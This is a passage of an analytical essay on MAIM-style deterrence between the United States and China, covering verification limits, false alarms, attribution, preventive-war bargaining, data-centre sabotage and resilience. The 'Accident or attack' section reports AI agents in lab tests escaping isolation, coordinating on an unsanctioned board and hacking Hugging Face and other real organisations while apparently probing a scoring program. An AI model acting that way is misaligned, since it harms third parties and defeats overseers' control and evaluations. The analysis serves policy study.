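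Arnold's third point is that frontier AI development is spread out. At least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, some of them at several sites. If each of twelve laboratories had an independent 5 percent chance of causing a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year would be about 46 percent. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that AI-assisted verification could eventually help with dispersed projects, but Arnold replies that the tools don't exist yet and may come too late.

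The last reason is that spying can itself cause escalation. An agent who has access to a laboratory's files to monitor its progress can also steal its methods and speed up the race. The laboratory's government has a strong incentive to hide the laboratory's progress and spread false information about it.

Satellites can photograph a data centre, its power lines and its cooling equipment, and a heat sensor might give some idea of how hard it is working. But no photograph can show whether the chips inside are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Such evidence was more useful during the Cold War, because the ABM Treaty limited radars and launchers that a satellite could count.

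Tracking chips has a similar limit. Hendrycks and Khoja mention location verification, which would check that chips are where their owners claim. It could expose smuggling but would not reveal what the chips were computing. Developers can also rent computing power in other countries, so counting the chips in China would not show how much computing Chinese companies can use. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on such rentals, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

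Inspectors inside a data centre could learn much more. They could look at what was running and check the developer's records against the electricity used. But they would need permission, and MIRI calls it circular to rely on the threat of sabotage to get it. To punish a violation, a state must first detect it, and under this plan it couldn't do so until the threat had already secured access for inspectors. The state could instead threaten something else the rival values, but MIRI notes that this would be a form of blackmail, which states have good reason to resist.

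Espionage is the only one of these methods that could reveal a secret plan without the owner's consent. Arnold thinks American laboratories are easier to infiltrate than Chinese ones, because their security is poor and China's government faces fewer restrictions on surveillance at home. The United States can learn something from the models that Chinese companies publish openly, but only after those models are finished. This imbalance is awkward for both MIRI's circle and MAIM, because the United States needs inspections more than China, which can already see American work.

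Premise 3 is therefore about half right, because rivals can see how much computing capacity a country is building but can't reliably see when someone starts using it for automated research.

### A false alarm at sea

Governments can also misread a rival because of their own analysts' use of AI. Lillis and Cohen (2026) described such a case in the CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. During the war with Iran that spring, an intelligence report circulating in the American military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began preparing to intercept the ship.

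Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarizes CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command put intelligence about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, which combined it with public sources and secret intercepts and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and found the mistake.

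CNN's story rests on four unnamed sources, and "almost started a war" is one source's judgement. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command that supplied the original intelligence responded to its questions. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* and other later articles repeat CNN's report, so they don't confirm it independently. A boarding might also have led to nothing worse than an angry protest from Beijing.

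Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, thinks the incident deserved more attention than the AI companies' warnings about rogue systems. It is a good example of Arnold's false positive, though it is irrelevant as evidence about rogue systems because people made every decision. It was also easier to check than a false alarm about AI would be, because the Americans could in principle have opened the containers, and there is no equivalent for a training run in a guarded building in another country.

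### Accident or attack

The events of 2026 added a question to the problem of attribution, which is whether anyone had ordered the attack at all.

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to work out how the test's scoring program worked.

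Anthropic had similar accidents. Anadolu Agency reported in July that three Anthropic models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, with some breaches dating back to April. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. Later that month, on the second day of Xi's visit to Washington, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. In The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), Cory Alpert wrote that this raised for the first time the prospect of AI causing hostile actions "without a political decision behind them".

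If the agents had broken into a Chinese AI laboratory instead, Chinese investigators would have found hundreds of coordinated intruders from an American company with government ties going through the files of a strategic project. That would closely resemble the early rungs of the MAIM ladder. The best evidence that the break-in was an accident, the agents' messages about the scoring program, would have been on OpenAI's computers.

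OpenAI could not immediately explain the attack either. According to its technical report on the incident, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and OpenAI worked out only on the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible. METR's report came out on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack. If Beijing had asked Washington for an explanation on 14 July, an American official would have honestly but wrongly denied any American involvement.

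A denial is weak evidence, because a government would deny an ordered attack too. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 20 percent chance that Washington ordered the intrusion. If they expect Washington to deny an accidental intrusion every time and an ordered one 95 percent of the time, a denial lowers their estimate only to about 19 percent.

Opening the company's records would be far more convincing. Suppose a government would allow this after 60 percent of accidents but only 5 percent of ordered attacks. The estimate would then fall to about 2 percent if the government allowed access and rise to about 37 percent if it refused. But an innocent government might well refuse, because the records would show a rival how the company's best agents work. Chinese investigators could also look for clues on their own side, such as whether the intruders took anything of military value or tried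 to hide. These clues would help, though a careful saboteur could make an attack look like a clumsy test.

The accidents also make real sabotage easier to deny. A state that disrupted a rival's project could now blame an escaped agent and cite several public precedents. The victim then has to decide whether to retaliate. Retaliating for an accident may start a conflict that nobody wanted, but sabotage won't work as a warning if the victim treats it as an accident.

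### The US-China incident channel

The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 could help with this problem. American officials had proposed it shortly before the summit, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that another round of talks would follow in November. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

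Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that the arrangement has no means of verification or enforcement. She compares it to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War rather than calling it arms control. Those measures were voluntary steps that made rivals more transparent to each other and accidental escalation less likely. Such modest measures address the risk of a misunderstood accident better than that of a deliberate race.

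By mid-November the United States and China were still setting up the channel. According to *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), an article from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, Bessent said in a speech that each country would use the channel to promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. A warning that arrives before the victim notices anything would be better evidence of an accident than a later denial, because a saboteur would rarely want to send such a warning.

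Much about a US-China AI hotline remains undecided. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. The same article quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who supports a hotline but finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway".

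Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement would not have applied to the break-ins, which came from company tests rather than military operations. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, gave 27 November as the date of the next round of AI talks.

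A channel between governments also depends on what companies know and are willing to tell their governments. In the Hugging Face case, the American government would have had nothing to report for at least the first week, because OpenAI had not yet recognised the agents as its own.

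## Preventive attack and the protection of AI projects

Premise 4 of MAIM is that rivals will be able to disable a dangerous AI project. A missile can certainly stop a computer, but it is harder to know how long the project would stay stopped. How much delay an attacker needs depends on why it attacks. Six months might be enough for a state that only wants time to catch up, but useless to one that expects to be helpless by the following year.

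### Why states fight to stop a rival's rise

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments should usually be able to find a bargain that leaves both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to find one. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise to behave well later, but nobody can hold it to the promise once it is strong, so its rival may prefer to fight now, even if each government knows exactly how strong the other is.

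Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), traced preventive war to large, rapid shifts in power. When power shifts slowly, the rising state can keep its rival content with a series of small concessions.

Suppose, for example, that two states divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. The winner of a war this year takes both prizes, while the winner of a war next year takes only the second. A war in either year reduces each state's payoff by 0.1. The declining state would win a war this year with probability *p*₁ and a war next year with a lower probability *p*₂.

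Fighting now is worth 2*p*₁ − 0.1 to the declining state. If it keeps the peace, the most that the rising state can give it this year is the whole of the first prize, 1. Next year the rising state has no reason to give it more than it could get by fighting, which is *p*₂ − 0.1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + *p*₂ − 0.1. The cost of war appears on both sides and cancels out, so the declining state prefers war now if

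2*p*₁ − 1 > *p*₂.

Let *p*₁ be 0.6, which makes the left-hand side 0.2. If *p*₂ is 0.1, war now is worth 1.1 and peace only 1, so the declining state attacks. If *p*₂ is 0.3, peace is worth 1.2, so the state doesn't attack.

On average, the war in the first case leaves the declining state with 1.1 and the rising state with 0.7, out of a total of 2. Both would do better with a peaceful split of 1.2 and 0.8. But that split would require the rising state to hand over 0.2 of next year's prize, and by then it would be strong enough to keep everything.

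Premise 1 of MAIM amounts to the claim that a rival's superintelligence would push *p*₂ close to zero. This is why Hendrycks and Khoja think no promise the United States made about how it would use its superintelligence would satisfy Russia.

The example fits AI badly in two respects, though. First, the cost of war cancels out only while it is small. A state that would lose by fighting next year can choose not to fight, so its share never falls below zero. With *p*₂ at 0.1, any cost above 0.2 makes war now worth less than 1, and the declining state keeps the peace. A nuclear war would cost far more than both prizes together, which is a reason to expect nuclear powers to try sabotage instead. Second, the example lets the winner keep both prizes for good, but a rival whose data centre is wrecked has not been conquered and can rebuild.

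### The record of attacks on nuclear programmes

The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes, which were also expensive projects that threatened to make a rival much harder to coerce. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, 2010) collects cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. The cases without an attack matter because a list of bombings alone would leave out the governments that considered attacking and decided against it.

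Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack another state's nuclear program, or seriously consider it, when they had fought that state before, when its government was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policies. China meets all three conditions for the United States, although the two armies last fought more than 70 years ago, in Korea.

Ten well-known cases, some of them later than the dataset, give an idea of how these decisions have gone.

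| Programme | Who attacked or considered it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1943–44 | Britain, Norway and the United States | Saboteurs and bombers stopped heavy-water production in occupied Norway |
| China, 1963–64 | United States | Considered an attack and rejected it |
| China, 1969 | Soviet Union | Hinted at a strike during border fighting, then negotiated |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel | Bombed the Osirak reactor |
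| Pakistan, 1980s | India | Considered an attack and rejected it |
| Iraq, 1991 | United States and allies | Bombed nuclear sites during the Gulf War |
| North Korea, 1994 | United States | Prepared a strike on a reactor, then negotiated |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel | Bombed a reactor after the United States declined to |
| Iran, until 2010 | Reportedly the United States and Israel | Damaged centrifuges with the Stuxnet program |
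| Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Israel and the United States | Bombed nuclear sites in two wars |

Six of the ten cases in the table ended in an attack. The true share is probably lower, since governments rarely publicise plans they have rejected. More important for AI, every programme attacked in these cases belonged to a state without nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union considered attacking China's programme in 1969, five years after the first Chinese test, but did not. Iraq did fire missiles towards Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, but an American-led coalition was already attacking Iraq, and the missiles did no serious damage. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so an attempt by either to bomb the other's AI project would have almost no precedent.

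William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the American debate over China from declassified records in *Whether to “Strangle the Baby in the Cradle”* (2000). President Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb so much that in July 1963 he had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about acting against the programme, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. American officials also considered air strikes and sabotage by agents from Taiwan. But a State Department study concluded in 1964 that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power much, and that an attack would at best delay the programme. In September President Johnson's senior advisers opposed an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb the following month.

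The bomb surprised American analysts, who had expected China to use plutonium. It used enriched uranium from a plant they had not thought was ready, so a strike on the suspected plutonium site might have missed the plant that supplied the bomb. The United States also found that it could live with a nuclear China, and President Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years later. In terms of the example, Kennedy had set *p*₂ too low.

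Israel's attack on Osirak in June 1981 stopped the reactor from ever operating, but it also made Iraq more determined to replace what it had lost. Drawing on Iraqi sources, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. The attack also forced his scientists onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Ten years later, despite a great deal of waste, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

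Stuxnet was a computer program that made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated in 2010 that it may have destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's nearly 9,000 centrifuges. The operation was cheap and fairly safe for whoever ordered it. No war followed, and neither the United States nor Israel has officially admitted responsibility. But Iran replaced the centrifuges, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

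### What the strikes on Iran achieved

The bombing of Iran is the most recent test, and Hendrycks and Khoja chose it as the model for MAIM. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. These dates come from a report by the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which the Iranian outlet Tabnak published in Persian. The agency's nuclear inspectors stopped work when the bombing began and left Iran at the end of June. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

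President Trump claimed that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. Eight months later, on 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. Trump has said the aim was to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon. The heavy fighting wound down in April.

By November 2026 the physical damage appeared to have lasted. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, had said in October that he saw no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the bombed sites. That is a delay of at least 16 months for the sites hit first.

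Before the first attack, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade. AP's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that Grossi thought this might be enough for as many as ten bombs. The agency no longer knows where the uranium is or what condition it is in. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* adds that in June Grossi described a "widespread impression" that it was still near Isfahan, where Iran had kept it before the war.

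No one from the IAEA has ever seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan either. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*, explains that Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025 and that inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day. Diplomats suspect that the plant is in a network of tunnels.

The attackers damaged Iran's nuclear program but lost knowledge of what it was doing. The IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The US State Department is now offering a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work. Grossi's remark about rebuilding is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it covers only known sites. An AI project would be even easier than a nuclear program to continue elsewhere,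 since its most valuable product is a set of files.

The loss of inspectors in Iran is bad news for the later stages of MAIM, which are supposed to include data centre inspections. The Business Times notes that military action against Iran has followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months. Iran accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for the attacks, and argues that it need not submit to full monitoring while the United States threatens it.

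Iran is an interested party, and the agency's board had found it in breach of its obligations the day before the bombing. A government that fully complied might expect better treatment. But Schelling argued that compellence requires the target to believe the pressure will stop if it gives in. A Chinese official could easily conclude from Iran's experience that inspections would be followed by bombing.

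### Data centres in the Gulf

Data centres have now been attacked too. On 1 March 2026, the day after the American and Israeli attack on Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) describes structural damage, lost power, and water damage from putting out the fires. The buildings had guards, fences and cameras, which can deter intruders but can't stop drones.

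Amazon designs its network to survive the loss of a building. It groups its data centres into regions, each with at least three separate zones, so that one zone can take over from another. AP observed that the disruption from the drone strikes stayed local, whereas earlier faults in Amazon's software had interrupted services around the world. But the zones of a region all lie within 100 kilometres of each other, which is far enough apart for a fire or a power cut but not for a war. Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* reported that the drones hit two of the three zones in the Emirates, and the third kept running.

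The damage lasted much longer than the first reports suggested. In September, The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reported that facilities in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline after more than six months, with no completion date for repairs. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, quotes Amazon admitting that it could not restore data held only in one of the Emirati zones. Customers with copies elsewhere could move to another region.

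These were ordinary cloud facilities, which store files and run services for banks and other businesses. The Journal notes that AI data centres tend to be far larger and so easier to hit. They are also far more expensive, at an estimated $50 billion or more per gigawatt. At that price, the five-gigawatt complex that the Emirates announced before the war would cost at least $250 billion. OpenAI was to be its first tenant but, according to people familiar with the project, had still not signed a lease in September.

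If fear of drones is the reason, the threat of attack has already discouraged one AI investment within reach of Iran. But OpenAI can still develop AI elsewhere, for example by renting computers in Texas. The Emirates relaxed their strict rules on keeping data in the country, and officials there have discussed putting data centres underground or surrounding them with drone defences.

The strikes also don't show whether a government would start a war over AI, because this war had already begun for other reasons. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expected that AI facilities might become targets in such a war, for example one over Taiwan.

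### How long sabotage would delay an AI project

The Gulf strikes suggest that an attack could close a data centre for half a year or more, but the project using it might lose much less time. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, and if they keep a recent copy at another site, an attack destroys only the work done since. The staff and their knowledge would probably survive too. The delay then depends mainly on how soon the developer can get enough chips somewhere else.

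A country that is building computing capacity quickly can quickly replace what it loses in an attack. If its capacity doubles every year and construction continues on schedule after the attack, the delay to an AI project depends on how much capacity the project needs.

| Share of capacity destroyed | Delay if the project needs today's capacity | Delay if it needs four times today's capacity |
|---|---|---|
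| 50% | 7 months | 2 months |
| 90% | 11 months | 3½ months |

Even losing 90 percent of its capacity would delay the country by less than a year, because it was already about to build as much as it had before the attack. A project that needed four times today's capacity would have had to wait two years anyway, and by then the lost computers would be a small part of the total. If the attack also stopped all construction for a year, every figure in the table would rise by 12 months. That might well happen, because investors and insurers would hesitate to put billions into a building that an enemy had just shown it could destroy. Better algorithms would shorten the delays by reducing the number of chips the project needed.

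The victim's government could also take chips from everyone else and give them to the leading laboratory. Suppose the laboratory uses a quarter of the country's computing capacity, and an attack destroys half of the country's total. If the government gives the laboratory all that remains, the laboratory will have twice as much as before the attack. The attacker would have to destroy more than three-quarters of the country's capacity to leave the laboratory worse off. In practice, chips scattered across many sites are harder to use for a single training run, and other businesses would protest, though a government under attack would find it easier to overrule them.

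Covert sabotage might cause a longer delay than an open attack of the same size, because the victim keeps working without knowing that anything is wrong. If engineers find a fault two months after it entered a training run, they have to go back to a clean copy and repeat two months of work. They can then check for the same fault in later runs, much as Iran could after the discovery of Stuxnet, so an attacker that relied on secrecy would need a new method each time.

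These estimates suggest delays of months to perhaps a couple of years, but they all rest on simple assumptions, and nobody has tried to stop a frontier AI project by force. Such delays might be valuable because, if a rival were three months from superintelligence, an extra year could let others catch up or give negotiators more time.

But MAIM has to last for some years, until states agree on something better. If each attack delayed a determined rival by one year, a five-year delay would take about five attacks. At a 5 percent risk of war each time, the total risk of war would be about 23 percent. The later attacks would also face a more alert victim. Premise 4 is therefore true in the short run and doubtful after that. Rivals can disable an AI project, but they probably can't keep it disabled without a nearly continuous campaign of attacks.

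### Whether protection provokes or prevents attack

Strategists disagree sharply about whether a government that fears sabotage should protect its AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues advise against it. Burying a large data centre would add years and enormous expense to its construction, and they think states could agree not to bury data centres, on the model of the ABM Treaty.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that if a rival ignored demands for transparency and several milder acts of sabotage, and then hardened its project, other states would have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". They warn that protection could leave weaker states with only violent options. A country like Russia, with little AI of its own, might prefer open war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

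Fortifying an AI project with concrete and anti-aircraft guns is stronger evidence of a bid for dominance when few ordinary developers do the same. Suppose officials think there is a 30 percent chance that a rival is making such a bid, and that 90 percent of bidders would fortify. If only 20 percent of ordinary developers would, seeing fortifications should raise the officials' estimate to about 66 percent. If 80 percent would, it should rise to only about 33 percent. Since March 2026, any company building in the Gulf has had an ordinary reason to want drone defences, and companies everywhere want to protect their models from theft. Protection is becoming normal, so it is weaker evidence of a bid than it was when MAIM was proposed.

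Staying vulnerable on purpose would also be difficult. Mueller points out that the American AI sector is large, has a lot of redundancy, and belongs mostly to private companies. The government could hardly order all of those companies to leave themselves open to attack. Even if it did, the vulnerability would reassure China only if Chinese leaders believed they could do enough damage to restrain Washington.

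Frelinger and Mueller, researchers at RAND, recommend the opposite approach, which they call AGI Rideout. In nuclear planning, a country "rides out" an attack when it absorbs the first blow before deciding how to respond, which is possible only if enough of its forces survive. Under AGI Rideout, the United States would make its AI industry resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster however the race goes and to keep as many choices open as possible, not to win the race or slow it.

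Mueller's own chapter lists ways to make an attack look futile: intercept the attack, hide the target, harden it, or have enough spares that losing it doesn't matter. He particularly likes resilience because it threatens nobody. Unlike most tanks and missiles bought for defence, a backup data centre can't be used to attack a neighbour.

The two-year example shows why this might work. With *p*₂ at 0.1, the declining state attacks only if its chance of success now is above 0.55. If protection lowers that chance from 0.6 to 0.5, the state no longer gains by attacking, although it still fears what is coming. But if it sees workers digging a bunker, it knows that its chance of success will soon fall, and it may attack while that chance is still 0.6. This problem is worst when burying a data centre. Copying files to another site or renting computers in several places mostly avoids it, because these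 steps take little time and attract little attention.

Mueller acknowledges other limits. A country has to pay for protection before it knows whether anyone will attack, and companies will resist measures that slow them down. Protecting most of an AI industry may achieve little if an attacker can target the part left exposed. Many cyberattackers also risk almost nothing, so poor odds won't discourage them, and resilience can reduce the harm from their attacks but won't make them rare.

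Mazarr's version, Resilient Equilibrium, combines the promise not to attack each other's AI with good intelligence on what the rival is doing, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and resilience across the whole of society. Beyond data centres, that resilience covers the power grid, much better cybersecurity, disaster recovery, and practice at working when systems fail. Mazarr expects the main danger to be a series of separate threats, such as a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen, and bombing a Chinese data centre would do nothing about most of them.

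The promise not to attack suffers from the commitment problem, since either side could break it the moment the other seemed about to win. Mazarr accepts that promises alone would not be enough. But one such promise has lasted through several armed clashes. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992. That agreement depends on each side telling the other where its sites are, whereas Mazarr wants the United States to hide and disperse parts of its AI industry while learning as much as possible about China's. If both countries did this, their secrecy would keep each from learning much about the other, and the fear of a secret breakthrough would grow.

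Both camps can cite the Cold War in their support because they compare an AI project to different military systems. The RAND authors liken it to a missile submarine, which makes everyone safer when it is hard to destroy. Hendrycks and his co-authors see it as closer to a missile defence that would leave the other side helpless once it worked, so protecting it during construction would only make the threat worse. Which comparison is better depends on premise 1. If AI advances gradually and nuclear deterrence survives, protecting a project gives rivals little reason for alarm, and resilience is the better policy. That seems the likelier case for large nuclear powers over the next decade.

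Resilience is much less attractive to someone whose main fear is that a developer will lose control of its AI. The spare sites and hidden copies that protect a project from foreign sabotage would also make it harder for anyone, including the developer's own government, to shut down an escaped system.

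## Whether a threat of sabotage would be carried out and obeyed

Premise 5 of MAIM is that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project despite the risk of war, and premise 6 is that the rival would foresee this and hold back. MAD also depended on a threat that a state might not carry out. A government whose cities had been destroyed was supposed to destroy the attacker's cities in return, and it is hard to say why any government would do that when the time came.

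### The puzzle of retaliation

A government threatens retaliation to prevent an attack. If the attack happens anyway, destroying the enemy's cities would not bring back the dead, and it would kill millions of people who had no say in the attack. A rival that follows this reasoning might conclude that it can attack safely because no retaliation would come.

Some invented numbers show why the government still wants the threat. Suppose a nuclear attack does 100 units of harm and retaliation does another 100. A government that truly intends to retaliate faces a 2 percent chance of attack, and one without that intention faces a 20 percent chance. The expected harm is 4 units with the intention (2 percent of 200) and 20 without it (20 percent of 100). But if the attack comes anyway, retaliating only raises the harm from 100 to 200.

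The philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, turned this into a problem about morality. He defined a "special deterrent situation" by four conditions:

1. The defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people in retaliation, or it can't prevent a terrible and unjust attack.
2. That intention would very likely prevent the attack.
3. The attack and the retaliation would both do enormous harm, and the retaliation would do about as much as the attack or less.
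4. If the attack came anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Kavka then adds one moral assumption, that people should do whatever has the best expected consequences when a huge amount of harm is at stake. He limits it to cases where failing to act would probably leave people suffering serious injustice and acting carries at most a small risk of doing something that is always wrong, such as deliberately killing the innocent.

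It follows that the defender is right to intend to retaliate, even though retaliating would be wrong. But a rational and good person can't form that intention, because nobody rational can intend to do something they know they will have conclusive reasons not to do. To form it, such a person would have to become worse on purpose, perhaps through re-education that left them vengeful. Kavka adds that governments that already have the intention might do wrong by reforming themselves.

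Many people would reject the first step, because they believe that intending to do wrong is itself wrong. Kavka replies that a deterrent intention is unusual because the defender wants it only for its effect on someone else, and if it works, the terrible act never happens. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan calls the argument from wrongful intentions probably the most widely accepted moral objection to nuclear deterrence. He rejects it, although he thinks there are other strong moral arguments against deterrence.

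A more practical objection is that the defender could bluff. Kavka accepts that bluffing will usually be a promising option, so few real situations meet his first condition. He thinks the nuclear balance might be one that does, because spies or leaks could expose a government that was bluffing.

### Whether retaliation could be rational

The puzzle remains even without moral premises. In 1984 the philosopher David Gauthier argued that carrying out a threat can be rational even after it has failed to deter. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh, 1991) sets out his reasoning. Gauthier holds that an intention is rational if having it best serves a person's aims. In the example, intending to retaliate cuts the expected harm from 20 to 4, so the intention is rational. He also holds that nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, so the retaliation must be rational too.

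That sounds like wishful thinking, since a conclusion isn't true just because it would be useful. Gauthier's better argument is that rational agents choose policies as well as single acts. A policy of retaliation prevents attacks only if the government would follow it, and a government that would reconsider after an attack never had the policy.

Mark Vorobej objected that retaliation is the best policy only until the attack comes. After that the best policy is to refrain, so even a government that chooses by policy should switch. If it knows this in advance, it can't sincerely adopt the policy of retaliating. Gauthier answered that when the government chose the policy, it had already taken into account that deterrence might fail. MacIntosh finds this answer inadequate because the policy had a good chance of preventing the attack when the government chose it, and that chance is gone. He thinks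 retaliation can be rational only for someone whose preferences have changed.

Vorobej seems right about any government that remains free to change its mind. Brams and Kilgour likewise thought Gauthier's calculation sensible only when prior commitments guarantee retaliation. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier acknowledged that he had sometimes departed significantly from his earlier views. According to MacIntosh (2022), Gauthier still defended keeping an assurance to cooperate in his later theory, but no longer defended carrying out a threat that had failed to deter.

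### What McNamara told two presidents

Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 1983 that he had privately advised both presidents never to use nuclear weapons first, and that he believed they had accepted the advice. Yet NATO's official policy was to threaten to use nuclear weapons if it could not stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe by other means. NATO formally adopted that strategy in 1967, while McNamara was still in office.

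By his account, then, the most important American threat in Europe was a bluff for some years, and no invasion came. The bluff stayed secret for well over a decade, which suggests that Kavka may have overestimated the danger of leaks, at least when only a few people know.

This evidence has limits. McNamara's advice concerned first use, so it reveals little about whether either president would have retaliated after a nuclear attack. Moscow may never have wanted to invade. McNamara was also campaigning for a no-first-use policy when he published his recollection. Still, the episode makes it hard to argue that a threat deters only if the people in charge mean to carry it out.

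### How a doubtful threat can deter

Schelling's explanation in *The Strategy of Conflict*, "the threat that leaves something to chance", didn't depend on anyone's resolve. A government can do things that make a nuclear war more likely to start through accident, panic or a local commander's mistake, without claiming that it would start one deliberately. The small Western garrison in Berlin could never have stopped the Soviet army, but a fight there might have led to a war that neither side could control. The Soviets therefore had reason to stay away even if they were sure that the president would never order a nuclear strike.

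A cruder solution, which Kavka mentions, is to hand control of the retaliation to people known to want revenge or to machines programmed to retaliate automatically. The Soviet Union partly automated its retaliation with Perimeter. Delegation makes the threat effective by removing the chance to reconsider, but this also makes a false alarm more dangerous.

The simplest explanation may be that rivals were unwilling to test the threat. A Soviet leader who was 95 percent sure the president was bluffing still faced a one in twenty chance of losing most of his country, and he could test the threat only once.

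### Why sabotage is easier to believe

A government that sabotages an AI project acts before the harm it fears, so the attack still has a purpose. The government doesn't need to be vengeful to carry out its threat, and others can believe the threat without solving Kavka's paradox. The philosopher David Lewis's *Devil's Bargains* warns against assuming that every case of deterrence is paradoxical. Threatening a cyberattack on a training run is a good example of one that isn't, because the attack would mostly damage machines and the saboteur would have reason to carry it out even if it had never made a threat. Whether it would attack depends on the decision rule given earlier.

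Wildeford and Delaney doubt the threat for a different reason: nobody knows whether the attack would work. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection to threatening a rival's whole industry. It is a weaker objection to threatening one project at a few known sites, although the developer could then move the work elsewhere.

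Sabotage is harder to justify morally than strategically. *Threats and Preemptive Practices* (Finkelstein, 2022) distinguishes harming someone to prevent a wrong from only threatening to. A person may kill someone they reasonably fear is about to kill them, and a military commander may threaten disproportionate retaliation even where carrying it out would ordinarily be impermissible. A government that keeps the peace by threatening cities can hope never to harm anyone, but sabotaging a laboratory does harm immediately. The saboteur therefore needs good evidence that the danger is real and close, and that evidence will usually be a forecast.

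Sabotage also loses its purpose if the rival completes a superintelligence that can block further attacks. The saboteur is then back in the position of a government whose deterrent has failed. The threat of sabotage is most believable shortly before the rival finishes, when it is also hardest to know how much time remains.

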